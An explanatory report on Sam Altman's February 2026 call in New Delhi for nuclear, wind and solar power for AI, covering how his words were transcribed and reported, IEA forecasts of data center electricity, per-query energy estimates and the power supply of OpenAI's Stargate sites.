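# Sam Altman's February 2026 call for nuclear power, wind and solar to supply AI

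## What Altman said in New Delhi, and the terms needed to follow it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. In an interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Altman called concern about AI's total energy use "fair" and said that "we need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly".

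The remark took a few seconds of a conversation lasting about an hour. It drew less attention than a comparison Altman made soon afterward between the energy it takes to train an AI model and the energy it takes to raise a human being. AI runs in data centers, buildings full of computer servers that draw power around the clock. Altman had already discussed energy with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, including why it is "the binding constraint to chip-building", in the words of the notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

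Altman was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, which ran from 16 to 20 February and drew representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. It was the fourth in a yearly series of international meetings on AI. In a speech there on Thursday 19 February, which was not about energy, Altman called for regulation and for a coordinating body something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) reports that he also praised how fast India was adopting AI.

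Altman made the energy remark a day later at Express Adda, a separate event that the newspaper The Indian Express hosted on the sidelines of the summit. Anant Goenka, executive director of The Indian Express Group, interviewed him. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial summary of the full hour-long interview, counts more than forty questions, on topics including China and Elon Musk.

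Several outlets confused the interview with Altman's summit speech. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, a report for Fortune, placed the interview at the summit itself, and Newser's *Altman* ran the remarks beneath a photograph of Thursday's speech. Business Today (2026) dated the interview to Saturday. Friday 20 February, the date in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), fits the other evidence: Altman had met Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, just before going on stage, and the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026) reproduces Modi's post about the meeting, dated the 20th. The confusion matters a little because readers who think the energy sentence came from a summit keynote will assume that someone drafted it, when Altman was answering quick-fire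 questions off the cuff.

### The answer, in order

The passage begins about 27 minutes into the Indian Express's video, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*. Altman first called worries about ChatGPT's water use "totally fake" and singled out the common online claim that each query uses 17 gallons. He said the worry had been real when data centers relied on evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water, but "now that we don't do that" it had "no connection to reality".

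Altman had good reason to reject the online claim that a query uses 17 gallons of water. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, quoted by Willison (2025), put the average query at about 0.000085 gallons, or a fifteenth of a teaspoon. The online figure is 200,000 times as large, so it would still be far too high even if OpenAI's own number were badly off. Altman's suggestion that data centers no longer use evaporative cooling is truer of OpenAI than of the industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56% of the world's data centers still use it in some form. OpenAI's complex at Abilene, Texas, will instead circulate the same water in a closed loop, after a first fill of 8 million gallons. ISACA, an association for technology professionals, complained that Altman's statements on resources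 "lack nuance" and doubted that anyone could give one round figure for the water used per query. The Free Press Journal reports that Altman, speaking from memory on a later podcast, estimated that 38,000 queries use about as much water as growing one California almond.

After dismissing the criticism about water, Altman turned to energy. "What is fair, though," he said, was concern about the total energy AI uses, because so many people now use it. He immediately followed this with the call for nuclear or wind and solar. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman was asked about electricity separately. But the published transcriptions read more like one continuous answer, and the word "though" refers back to the water claim, so Altman seems to have made the concession unprompted.

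Goenka then cited an earlier conversation with Bill Gates and asked whether one ChatGPT query really uses as much energy as 1.5 iPhone battery charges, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*. Business Today gives the figure as a single charge, down from an earlier estimate of ten. "There's no way it's anything close to that much," Altman answered. According to TechCentral.ie, Gates had also cited the efficiency of the human brain as a sign of how much AI could still improve, which may have prompted Altman's best-known lines of the day. Altman said people complain about the energy it takes to train a model, "but it also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He counted twenty years of life, all the food eaten in that time, and before that the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.

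### The wording, and what headlines did to it

The Indian Express released the session as a video and then, on 24 February, as a 50-minute audio episode, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026). Other outlets' transcriptions of the key sentence differ by only a few words. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* (2026) has the roughest version, which probably counts in its favor, since editors rarely introduce bad grammar. In it, Altman begins "What is fair though is the energy consumption, not per query, but in total", continues "because the world is now using so much AI is real", and ends with the need to "move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly".

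The transcribers disagreed only about the stray words "is real". Business Today printed "which is real", as though Altman meant that the use of AI is real. 9News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Defends AI Resource Usage* (2026) started a new sentence there, "It is real". My best guess is that he lost track of a long clause and meant that the energy consumption is real, which is also how Stellar Moments took it. The difference is minor, and the key phrase, "nuclear or wind and solar very quickly", is identical in eWeek, Business Today, 9News, TechCrunch and TechRadar.

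Only Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription gives three alternatives, "nuclear, or wind, or solar". The others give two (nuclear, or wind and solar together). A conjunction in a spoken answer is weak evidence of what Altman meant, but it is clear enough that he named nuclear first, also named wind and solar, and expressed no preference between the options.

Several outlets changed Altman's meaning when they summarized him. The subheading of Observer's *Sam Altman Defends A.I. Energy Use With Human Comparison, Sparking Debate* (2026) mentions his call "for nuclear expansion to power data centers" but omits wind and solar. TechCentral.ie wrote of "nuclear and renewable energy sources", and Stellar Moments of "nuclear plus renewables". Both summaries changed his "or" to "and", and renewables include hydropower, geothermal heat and the burning of plant matter, none of which he mentioned. eWeek quoted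 the sentence accurately but also reported an argument that governments and companies should accelerate their investment. Altman may well believe that, but the quoted words don't mention investment or governments. The subject of his sentence was "we", which TechCrunch took to mean the world. That is the natural reading, since Altman had just spoken of the world using so much AI.

### The first reactions

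Most of the anger was about the comparison with people. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote on X that he did not want a world in which "we equate a piece of technology to a human being", and that technology should "quietly recede into the background". Others on social media called the comparison dehumanizing, according to eWeek. TechSpot considered it especially ill-judged at a time when AI executives were warning of enormous job losses. Gusain (2026), writing for the Indian outlet Firstpost, found outrage but also applause from some people who were glad that Altman had called out misinformation about water.

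The environmental objection received less coverage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions "sustainability advocates" among the critics, but Vembu is the only critic it quotes. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, stated the objection most clearly. He granted that human intelligence uses energy too, but said this missed the point, which is whether billions of AI queries a day create new demand for energy.

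A person and a model each use energy in two stages, first to learn and then to answer questions. In his reply, Altman complained that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a question, which biases the comparison against the model. He said the fair test is to compare the energy a trained model needs to answer a question with the energy a human needs to answer the same one. On that measure, he said, "probably AI has already caught up". His demand to compare like with like is sound, whether or not he is right about the result, and it deserves a fairer reading than it mostly got.

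The claim is also narrower and more tentative than some coverage suggested. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* left out the "probably". Techzine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects no space-based data centers this decade* reported Altman as saying that ChatGPT uses no more resources over its entire lifetime than the average human being, which is a different and far bolder claim.

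Even on the generous reading, the reply has several problems. The hundred billion ancestors count towards the energy behind a language model as well as a person, because language models learn from what people have written. A person eats whether or not a chatbot takes the question, so the chatbot's electricity is used in addition to the food. Low energy use per answer doesn't show that the answer was worth having, and a query that nobody would have put to a human saves no human effort. The biggest problem is one Altman had raised a minute earlier, when he said that the fair concern was the total and not the single query. The total can rise while energy per answer falls, if the number of answers grows faster. The human comparison therefore doesn't affect the case for new power plants, whether or not it is correct.

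### What the remark leaves open

Altman did not say how much electricity AI would need. Elsewhere in the hour he indicated the scale by asking how many graphics processors (the chips that run AI) each person would like working for them, and multiplying by eight billion people. He called the result "the most expensive, complex infrastructure project the world has ever collectively taken on". He also dismissed the idea of putting data centers in orbit this decade, partly because launches cost too much compared with power on Earth. So a very large amount of electricity has to be generated on Earth.

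Quantities of electricity are measured in units of power or energy, which people often confuse. Power is the rate at which something makes or uses electricity, and energy is the total amount over time. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that an average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of energy, which is about what an oven uses in a little over a second or an efficient light bulb uses in a couple of minutes. The oven uses that energy faster because it draws roughly a hundred times as much power.

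The usual units of power for power stations and data centers are the megawatt (MW), which is a million watts, and the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, or roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, puts the cost of filling a 1 GW site with computing hardware at close to $80 billion, TechRadar reports. Energy on this scale is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data center that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

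Power plants do not run continuously, and Altman's "or" obscures how much nuclear, wind and solar differ in this respect. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. A 400-watt rooftop solar panel that averages 80 watts over the year, counting nights and cloudy days, has a capacity factor of 20%. If a data center draws a steady 1 GW and solar farms have a capacity factor of 25%, matching its yearly consumption takes 4 GW of panels. Those panels supply nothing at midnight, so the data center also needs batteries, a grid connection or another plant. A reactor can run day and night but has to shut down for refueling and repairs. A gigawatt of one source therefore cannot simply replace a gigawatt of another, and Altman did not mention storage or backup.

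"Nuclear" is ambiguous too, because it can mean fission or fusion. Every nuclear power station in operation uses fission, which splits heavy atoms to produce heat. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine. Some companies want to build small modular reactors, which are fission reactors of up to about 300 MW that would be largely made in a factory. Fusion joins light atoms together, as the Sun does, and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. To do so, a plant would have to produce net electricity, meaning more than it uses to run. Altman has invested in both fission and fusion companies, and in 2023 he discussed the future of energy with David Kirtley, the head of the fusion company Helion, in a conversation that OpenAI recorded at its office. Somebody who knew this history might have thought "nuclear" included fusion that Friday, while most of the audience probably pictured ordinary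 reactors. The difference affects how to read "very quickly", the only hint of a date that Altman gave, because engineers know how to build a fission plant but have not yet built a working commercial fusion plant.

He also did not say who should pay. A technology company that wants new power often signs a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity. The company may sign before the plant is built, which can help the developer borrow money for construction, but the plant supplies no electricity until it is finished. The contract also does not route the plant's output directly to the buyer. If the data center and the plant share a grid, the data center runs on whatever mix of electricity the grid is carrying at that moment.

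The alternative is on-site generation, where a company builds power plants at the data center to supply it directly, with or without a grid connection. These plants can use solar panels, natural gas turbines or, in theory, small reactors. Altman did not mention natural gas in his answer.

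## Measurements and forecasts: how much electricity AI uses

When Altman called concern about AI's energy use fair, he was talking about the total. The best-known estimate of that total comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 32 member countries. Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarizes a report from April 2026. The whole world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centers accounted for about 1.7%. (Another IEA page gives 1.5% for 2025, but that fits the agency's numbers for 2024.)

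AI used only part of the 485 TWh, because data centers also stream films, store photographs and run payrolls. The IEA counts "AI-focused" data centers separately, and their electricity consumption rose 50% in 2025. That count leaves out the AI that runs in ordinary data centers.

In November 2026 the agency's yearly World Energy Outlook projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). AI drives most of the growth. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news item on the outlook, reports that data centers built for AI will receive about three quarters of the new investment up to 2030. The April report expects AI-focused consumption to triple by 2030. If those data centers used a little over a third of the 485 TWh that all data centers used in 2025,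 they would also account for about three quarters of the increase in electricity use.

An increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh a year is 515 TWh. One gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 TWh, so the world would need about another 59 GW running continuously, equivalent to roughly 59 large reactors that never stopped. Spread over five years, that is nearly 12 GW of continuous output to add each year. The 485 TWh that the world's data centers used in 2025 works out to an average of about 55 GW.

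### How the IEA gets its numbers

Data centers have electricity meters, but nobody collects the readings from all of them, so the IEA has to model the total. In outline, such a model multiplies the estimated number of running servers by the average power each draws, then adds the electricity for cooling and other equipment. A million servers averaging 5 kilowatts each, plus 20% for cooling, would draw 6 GW and use about 53 TWh a year. If the modelers overestimated the average draw by 10%, they would overstate the total by about 5 TWh.

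The agency also uses satellite images to track the construction of the largest AI sites. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full April report by Spencer and Singh, lists outside reviewers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral, but none from OpenAI. The reviewers also include Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and people outside the data center business, such as the independent analyst Jonathan Koomey, which offers some protection against industry bias.

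The data are weakest on how people use AI. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use it. The agency instead cites indirect signs, such as major AI providers reporting a threefold rise in active users and a fivefold rise in revenue over the past year. It asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

Forecasts add further uncertainty, since each scenario describes only one possible future. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the 1,000 TWh figure to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep every pledge.

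The projection also has to account for both the energy used per AI task, which has been falling at least tenfold a year according to the IEA, and rapid growth in the number and difficulty of tasks people request. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell exactly tenfold that year for every kind of task, they would have completed fifteen times as many tasks as in 2024. The true number is unknown because users also moved to heavier tasks, but the example roughly illustrates Altman's distinction between total energy use and the energy used by a single query.

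Small differences in the annual growth rate add up over five years. At 15% a year, 485 TWh becomes about 975 TWh by 2030, and at 20% it becomes about 1,200 TWh. The IEA's figure of 1,000 TWh implies growth of a little under 16% a year, so consumption would double by 2030 even if it grew slightly more slowly than the 17% of 2025.

The IEA's forecast for data centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little. In April 2025 it was 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later it was 950 TWh, and by November it was about 1,000. Investment boomed in the meantime, but bottlenecks held the near-term outlook down, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides from June. The bottlenecks include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and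 transmission lines, as well as computer memory and advanced chip packaging. New power plants would not relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, which the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

### What one ChatGPT query uses

In June 2025, Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. That figure contradicts the claim he rejected in New Delhi, that a query uses as much energy as one and a half iPhone battery charges. An iPhone battery stores roughly 15 watt-hours, so one and a half charges would be about 22 watt-hours, more than sixty times his figure.

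The figure of 0.34 watt-hours is plausible for a plain text query. The IEA says a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time, and a 100-watt television uses 0.34 watt-hours in about twelve seconds. The agency also calculates that replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use today.

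If people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion queries a day and each uses 0.34 watt-hours, the total is 850 MWh a day, or an average of about 35 MW. Keegan did a similar calculation in *Here’s how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month*, soon after Altman published the per-query figure. A few traditional data centers together draw about 35 MW, since the IEA puts their typical demand at 10 to 25 MW each. OpenAI's campus at Abilene is 1.2 GW, so 35 MW is only about 3% of its size.

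ChatGPT would have to answer about 85 billion queries a day, or ten for every person alive, to use 1.2 GW at 0.34 watt-hours per query. So either OpenAI and its partners are building far too much capacity, or most of the electricity is for something other than the average query of June 2025.

Altman's sentence is consistent with the second explanation, because he didn't say which models the average covered or whether it included image requests, cooling, idle servers or training. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed a real number to compare with inflated media estimates, but listed what was missing from it. Scott Logic (2025), a software consultancy, similarly complained that the figures look reassuringly small only because they come without context.

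Energy use probably depends most on the kind of task. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent (doing a job in many steps, with little human input) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A task that used a hundred times the average Altman gave would take 34 watt-hours, more than two iPhone charges. So the claim he dismissed is far too high for an ordinary question but not for the heaviest tasks.

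A few heavy tasks can also greatly raise the average. If 99 queries in 100 used 0.34 watt-hours and the hundredth used a thousand times as much, the average would be about 3.7 watt-hours, eleven times Altman's figure, and 2.5 billion queries a day would need about 390 MW instead of 35 MW. Altman's average presumably included some heavy tasks already, but the IEA reports that they have been becoming more popular. An average from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity a data center opening in 2027 will use, even if it was accurate when he published it.

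Total electricity use also depends on the number of requests. The Decoder calculated in *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* that Altman's figure for a ChatGPT query was about what Google reported for a search in 2009, but noted that people probably send a chatbot many more requests. OpenAI also sells its models to businesses, whose software can use them without anyone opening ChatGPT. The company has to train new models and run existing ones, and it needs spare capacity for busy hours and growth. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of how much of a campus each of these takes up.

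### Training a model and raising a person

Altman gave no energy figures when he compared training a model to raising a human, but the human side can be estimated from food. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, which adds up to about 17,000 kilowatt-hours (17 MWh) over twenty years, an average of just under 100 watts. This estimate is rough because small children eat less, and the calories don't include the energy used in farming and cooking.

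By the age of 20, a person has eaten food containing about 17 MWh of energy. A data center drawing 100 MW uses that much in about ten minutes. AI companies disclose little about the energy they use for training, but a hypothetical run that drew all 100 MW for 90 days would use 216,000 MWh, or about 12,700 times as much as the person's food.

Altman's side has a good reply, which is that one trained model can serve millions of people at once. If the hypothetical model answered 2.5 billion queries a day for a year before a newer one replaced it, its training would add about 0.24 watt-hours to each answer. That is a large addition to 0.34, but still a small amount of electricity. (If the hundred billion ancestors count as well, at 17 MWh each, the human side grows to about sixty years of the world's current electricity use. One can get almost any result by choosing where to start counting.)

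How much electricity AI will need in 2030 depends on how many models companies train, how large they are and how much people use them. The arithmetic above doesn't predict any of these. The hypothetical training run uses 0.04% of the electricity the world's data centers used in 2025, so a thousand such runs a year would use about 40% of that total.

### Forecasts against lists of projects

Developers' plans imply far faster growth than the IEA's forecast. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, published by the IET, a British engineering institution. The tripling in the title is for AI-focused data centers, while the IEA forecasts a doubling for all data centers. In some of the main growth markets, demand from planned data centers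 would exceed today's peak demand if developers built them all, according to the IEA, as reported by Eastmoney.

Britain almost certainly won't build all of its proposed data centers in the next few years. The proposals come close to the 59 GW of continuous demand that the IEA expects data centers to add worldwide by 2030. They also match the projected capacity of all 93 large "AI factories" mentioned in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). A developer can apply for grid connections in several places and build wherever one is approved first, so a list of applications can count the same project more than once.

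The IEA used satellites to track American data center projects that intend to burn natural gas on site, and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. Some of the rest may be at an earlier stage, so they won't necessarily fail. But estimating electricity demand by adding up announced projects probably overstates it several times over.

Finished data centers also use less power than their stated capacity. Operators install servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first, according to the IEA. A 1 GW campus that is half full might draw 500 MW for a year or more, while the utility must plan for the full 1 GW.

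The forecast could still be too low. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive scenarios less likely before 2030, but that demand could exceed the forecast after that if suppliers catch up and energy-intensive uses spread. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the agency expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. The forecast could also be too high, because data centers have become too expensive for companies to fund by themselves. If investors lose confidence in AI, some of the demand will never appear, and utilities that built plants for it will need to find other customers.

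### A small share of the world's electricity, and a heavy local load

The IEA forecasts that the world will use about 33,600 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers' 1,000 TWh would be about 3% of that. The Star's article mistakenly gives this as 3% of global energy. Electricity is only part of the energy people use, so data centers' share of all energy would be much smaller.

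Data centers would account for about a tenth of the growth in electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and the rest would come from things like factories, air conditioners and electric cars. Investors also seem to see AI as a modest part of that growth. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no general boost for energy companies, although makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and some nuclear companies, had become more closely tied to AI.

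AI's indirect effects could be larger than its own consumption. The IEA estimates that AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% if it speeds up economic growth. If companies overcome the barriers to using AI to save energy, they could save more than 13 exajoules that year, or about 3,600 TWh. I put less weight on these estimates than on the forecast for data centers because they depend on how whole economies respond. The savings also depend on many people doing things they don't yet do.

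Global shares don't show how data centers affect the places where they are built. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total electricity use in the United States will grow by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centers a major cause. That is slower than AI's own growth, but utilities have to find the extra power in particular places, often near existing clusters of data centers.

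AI's electricity demand is also concentrated in small spaces. By 2027 a rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The load can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, so operators increasingly need batteries to smooth it. Supplying this energy to one site may be difficult even for a grid that could easily supply the same amount to scattered homes.

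Whether a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills depends on the grid. Where supply is tight, it can force a utility to build new plants and lines, and prices may rise. The IEA argues that where a region has power to spare, a large and steady customer spreads the fixed costs and can bring prices down. Regulators also decide who pays for upgrades. Data centers draw local complaints about water too. In February 2026, the month Altman spoke, communities in the Malaysian state of Johor protested against how much water AI data centers use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

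Power sources vary just as much from place to place. Kitson reports that the IEA expects renewables to meet about 70% of data centers' electricity demand in the European Union by 2030. It expects coal to supply nearly half of the power for AI data centers in China, and natural gas to supply around 60% of data centers' electricity in the United States, leaving about 40% for nuclear, wind, solar and all other sources. Worldwide, the agency expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centers to rise 70% by 2030.

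## Site records: how OpenAI's data centers get their power

Natural gas is the largest planned source of power for OpenAI's American data centers, and none has a dedicated nuclear plant. Most of the sites belong to Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and other backers. The partners aimed to spend $500 billion on 10 GW of data centers. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the partners picked five new sites in September 2025 after a contest that drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states.

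### Who owns the buildings, the chips and the power plants

OpenAI usually doesn't own the land, buildings, chips or power plants at its data center sites. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, Lancium controls the land. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a trade directory, the developer Crusoe built eight data center buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI. Oracle also owns the chips, and Crusoe built the gas plant next door. The arrangement is similar elsewhere. In New Mexico, Oracle will lease the buildings from BorderPlex Digital for 18 years. In Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, SoftBank owns the chips rather than Oracle.

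The main reason is money. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. IBM's Arvind Krishna put the hardware alone at $80 billion, so both estimates are very uncertain. Altman said at Abilene in September 2025 that OpenAI struggles to buy chips up front because the revenue from them arrives over many months. With other companies buying the chips, he said, "We can kind of like pay as we go".

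Somebody else then has to borrow the money, and lenders want to know what happens if OpenAI can't pay its rent. At a campus planned for Pike County, Ohio, chipmaker Nvidia has promised to cover part of that risk, up to $105 billion. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia would generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what the owners recover from a new tenant or a sale, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that money.

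As a tenant, OpenAI seldom builds or owns the power plants that supply it, so the permits and turbine orders are in other companies' names. It still has much influence, because few of these campuses would exist without it as the customer. It also owns a stake in SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the Milam County and Pike County sites.

### Seven sites in April, nine by late 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey first published on 17 April, covered seven American sites with about 9.6 GW planned and 0.6 GW running. Three of them, totaling about 5.4 GW, had or would have gas plants on site. Another three would draw on the grid, and Milam County would get most of its power from new plants of an unknown type. The survey listed no dedicated nuclear supply for any site. On 23 April, Epoch AI halved its figure for running capacity to 0.3 GW because Oracle had posted that only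 200 MW was operational at Abilene.

The 200 MW and 0.3 GW figures describe the same buildings. Oracle's 200 MW is IT power, the electricity used by servers and networking equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically 20% to 50% higher. Companies switch between the two measures without saying so, which distorts comparisons between campuses. The table uses IT power except for Effingham County, Georgia, where only the size of the utility contract is public.

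| Site | Running (MW) | Planned (MW) | Expected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 618 in September; 824 in November (estimate) | 824 | November 2026 (estimate) | Grid and on-site gas turbines |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 1,400 | November 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | End of 2028 | On-site fuel cells |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 857 | End of 2028 | Mostly new plants and storage, type unknown |
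| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 902 | End of 2028 | Grid, with 70% from solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 988 | End of 2028 | Grid, plus batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | 214 | Early 2027 | Probably grid |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 0 | 3,200 (total power) | 2032 | Grid |
| Pike County, Ohio | 0 | About 8,000 | 2032 | Grid, with up to 9.2 GW of new gas plants |

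Only the Abilene site is running. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had handed over six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* extrapolates from the pace of earlier buildings to estimate that the last two started around 1 November. Oracle gave no date for them.

The other dates are even less certain. For the Shackelford County site, near Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment to the completion dates in state building filings, which gives August 2027 for the first of ten buildings. For Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* adds a year to the two to two and a half years that comparable projects have needed to reach 1 GW, because delays are more common than early finishes. SB Energy lists the Milam campus at about 750 MW, slightly less than Epoch AI's figure.

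Lordstown is the most doubtful entry. Baxtel reports that the former General Motors factory there will now make data center equipment, after the city banned new data centers. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* reports that satellite images from this summer show a data center under construction, with most of its roof in place. Including or excluding the site's 214 MW hardly changes the total.

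The nine sites' total facility power comes to roughly 23 GW, about 5% of it at Abilene. Data centers typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. At 70%, the nine sites would draw about 16 GW, more than a quarter of the average draw of all the world's data centers in 2025. About two thirds of the 23 GW is at sites whose plans depend mainly on new gas supply. Pike County, where construction of the gas plants has not begun, accounts for more than half of that gas-dependent capacity.

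### How outsiders measure a data center

Epoch AI starts with satellite images. A large AI data center has rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, backup generators lined up beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI compares images taken over time to determine when the land was cleared, the roofs were built and the equipment arrived.

Analysts can also use the cooling units to estimate how much power the servers will use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. They count the units and the fans on each, then use the specifications of hundreds of similar products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. They divide that figure by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get IT power, then multiply by about 1.2 to 1.4 to get total facility power. If a company has disclosed how many chips it has, analysts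 can instead multiply that number by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI trusts the chip method more but can use it less often.

Air permits provide much of the remaining information. American developers normally need one to run diesel generators or gas turbines, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings and the size of each engine. At Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Across its database, Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that the site in Shackelford County is several times the size of the one in Lordstown, but not to determine whether the site in Milam County is 750 or 857 MW.

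The April correction shows that the method is weakest at determining when a building starts running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished from above on 24 March, but Oracle's post a month later implied that they weren't yet running. Images show equipment, but a building can have all its equipment for months before the servers are working.

The annual fuel mix is even harder to determine. A photograph of a turbine doesn't show how many hours it ran, and an air permit limits a plant's emissions but doesn't show how much it will actually emit. Drone heat images can show that a plant is running, but only on the day of the flight. Working out how much of a campus's electricity came from gas in a given year would require fuel records, grid meter readings and the utility's hourly generation. OpenAI has promised to publish yearly figures on project-related energy use at Pike County, which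 could help if they include the energy sources.

### Abilene: is the gas plant a backup?

On 23 September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle showed the half-built Abilene campus to politicians and journalists. "We're burning gas to run this data center," Altman said at the event, adding that Stargate would use several kinds of power in the long run. Company officials described the gas plant as a backup, better than the usual diesel generators, and said most of the electricity came from the regional grid. According to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, Crusoe says the grid connection allows the campus to "primarily draw from the region's robust and growing supply of renewable energy".

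Altman and Crusoe could both be right. The Texas grid runs on gas as well as wind and solar, so a data center connected to it burns gas indirectly even when its own turbines are off. The on-site plant was also unfinished when Altman spoke, with five turbines in place and five under construction in a satellite image from three days later. An existing 200 MW substation could already supply the first two buildings.

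By the following spring the turbines were probably more than a backup. The April survey found that Abilene was running on a mix of on-site gas and grid power, including local wind. Buildings 3 and 4 were about to start. The full campus would need a much larger substation of 1 GW, which looked nearly complete in January and complete by late July. Cleanview suspects that the turbines served as a main supply at first and would become a backup once the full grid connection was live. That seems the most likely account, and it fits both Altman's remark and Crusoe's description.

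The on-site gas plant has a capacity of 360 MW. The eight buildings at Abilene need about 1.2 GW at full load, so the plant could keep only two or three of them running through a grid failure. If it ran nonstop for a year, it would produce about 3.2 TWh, while a 1.2 GW campus averaging 70% of capacity would use about 7.4 TWh. The plant could therefore supply anywhere from almost none of the campus's electricity to a little over 40%, and public records don't narrow that range much.

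Crusoe may add more turbines at Abilene. It ordered 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025, nearly 1 GW in all. Together with 180 MW of smaller turbines from another maker, they would nearly match the campus's 1.2 GW. Cleanview thinks most or all of them could be for Abilene, but Crusoe hasn't said where they will go, and it has other large projects that could use them.

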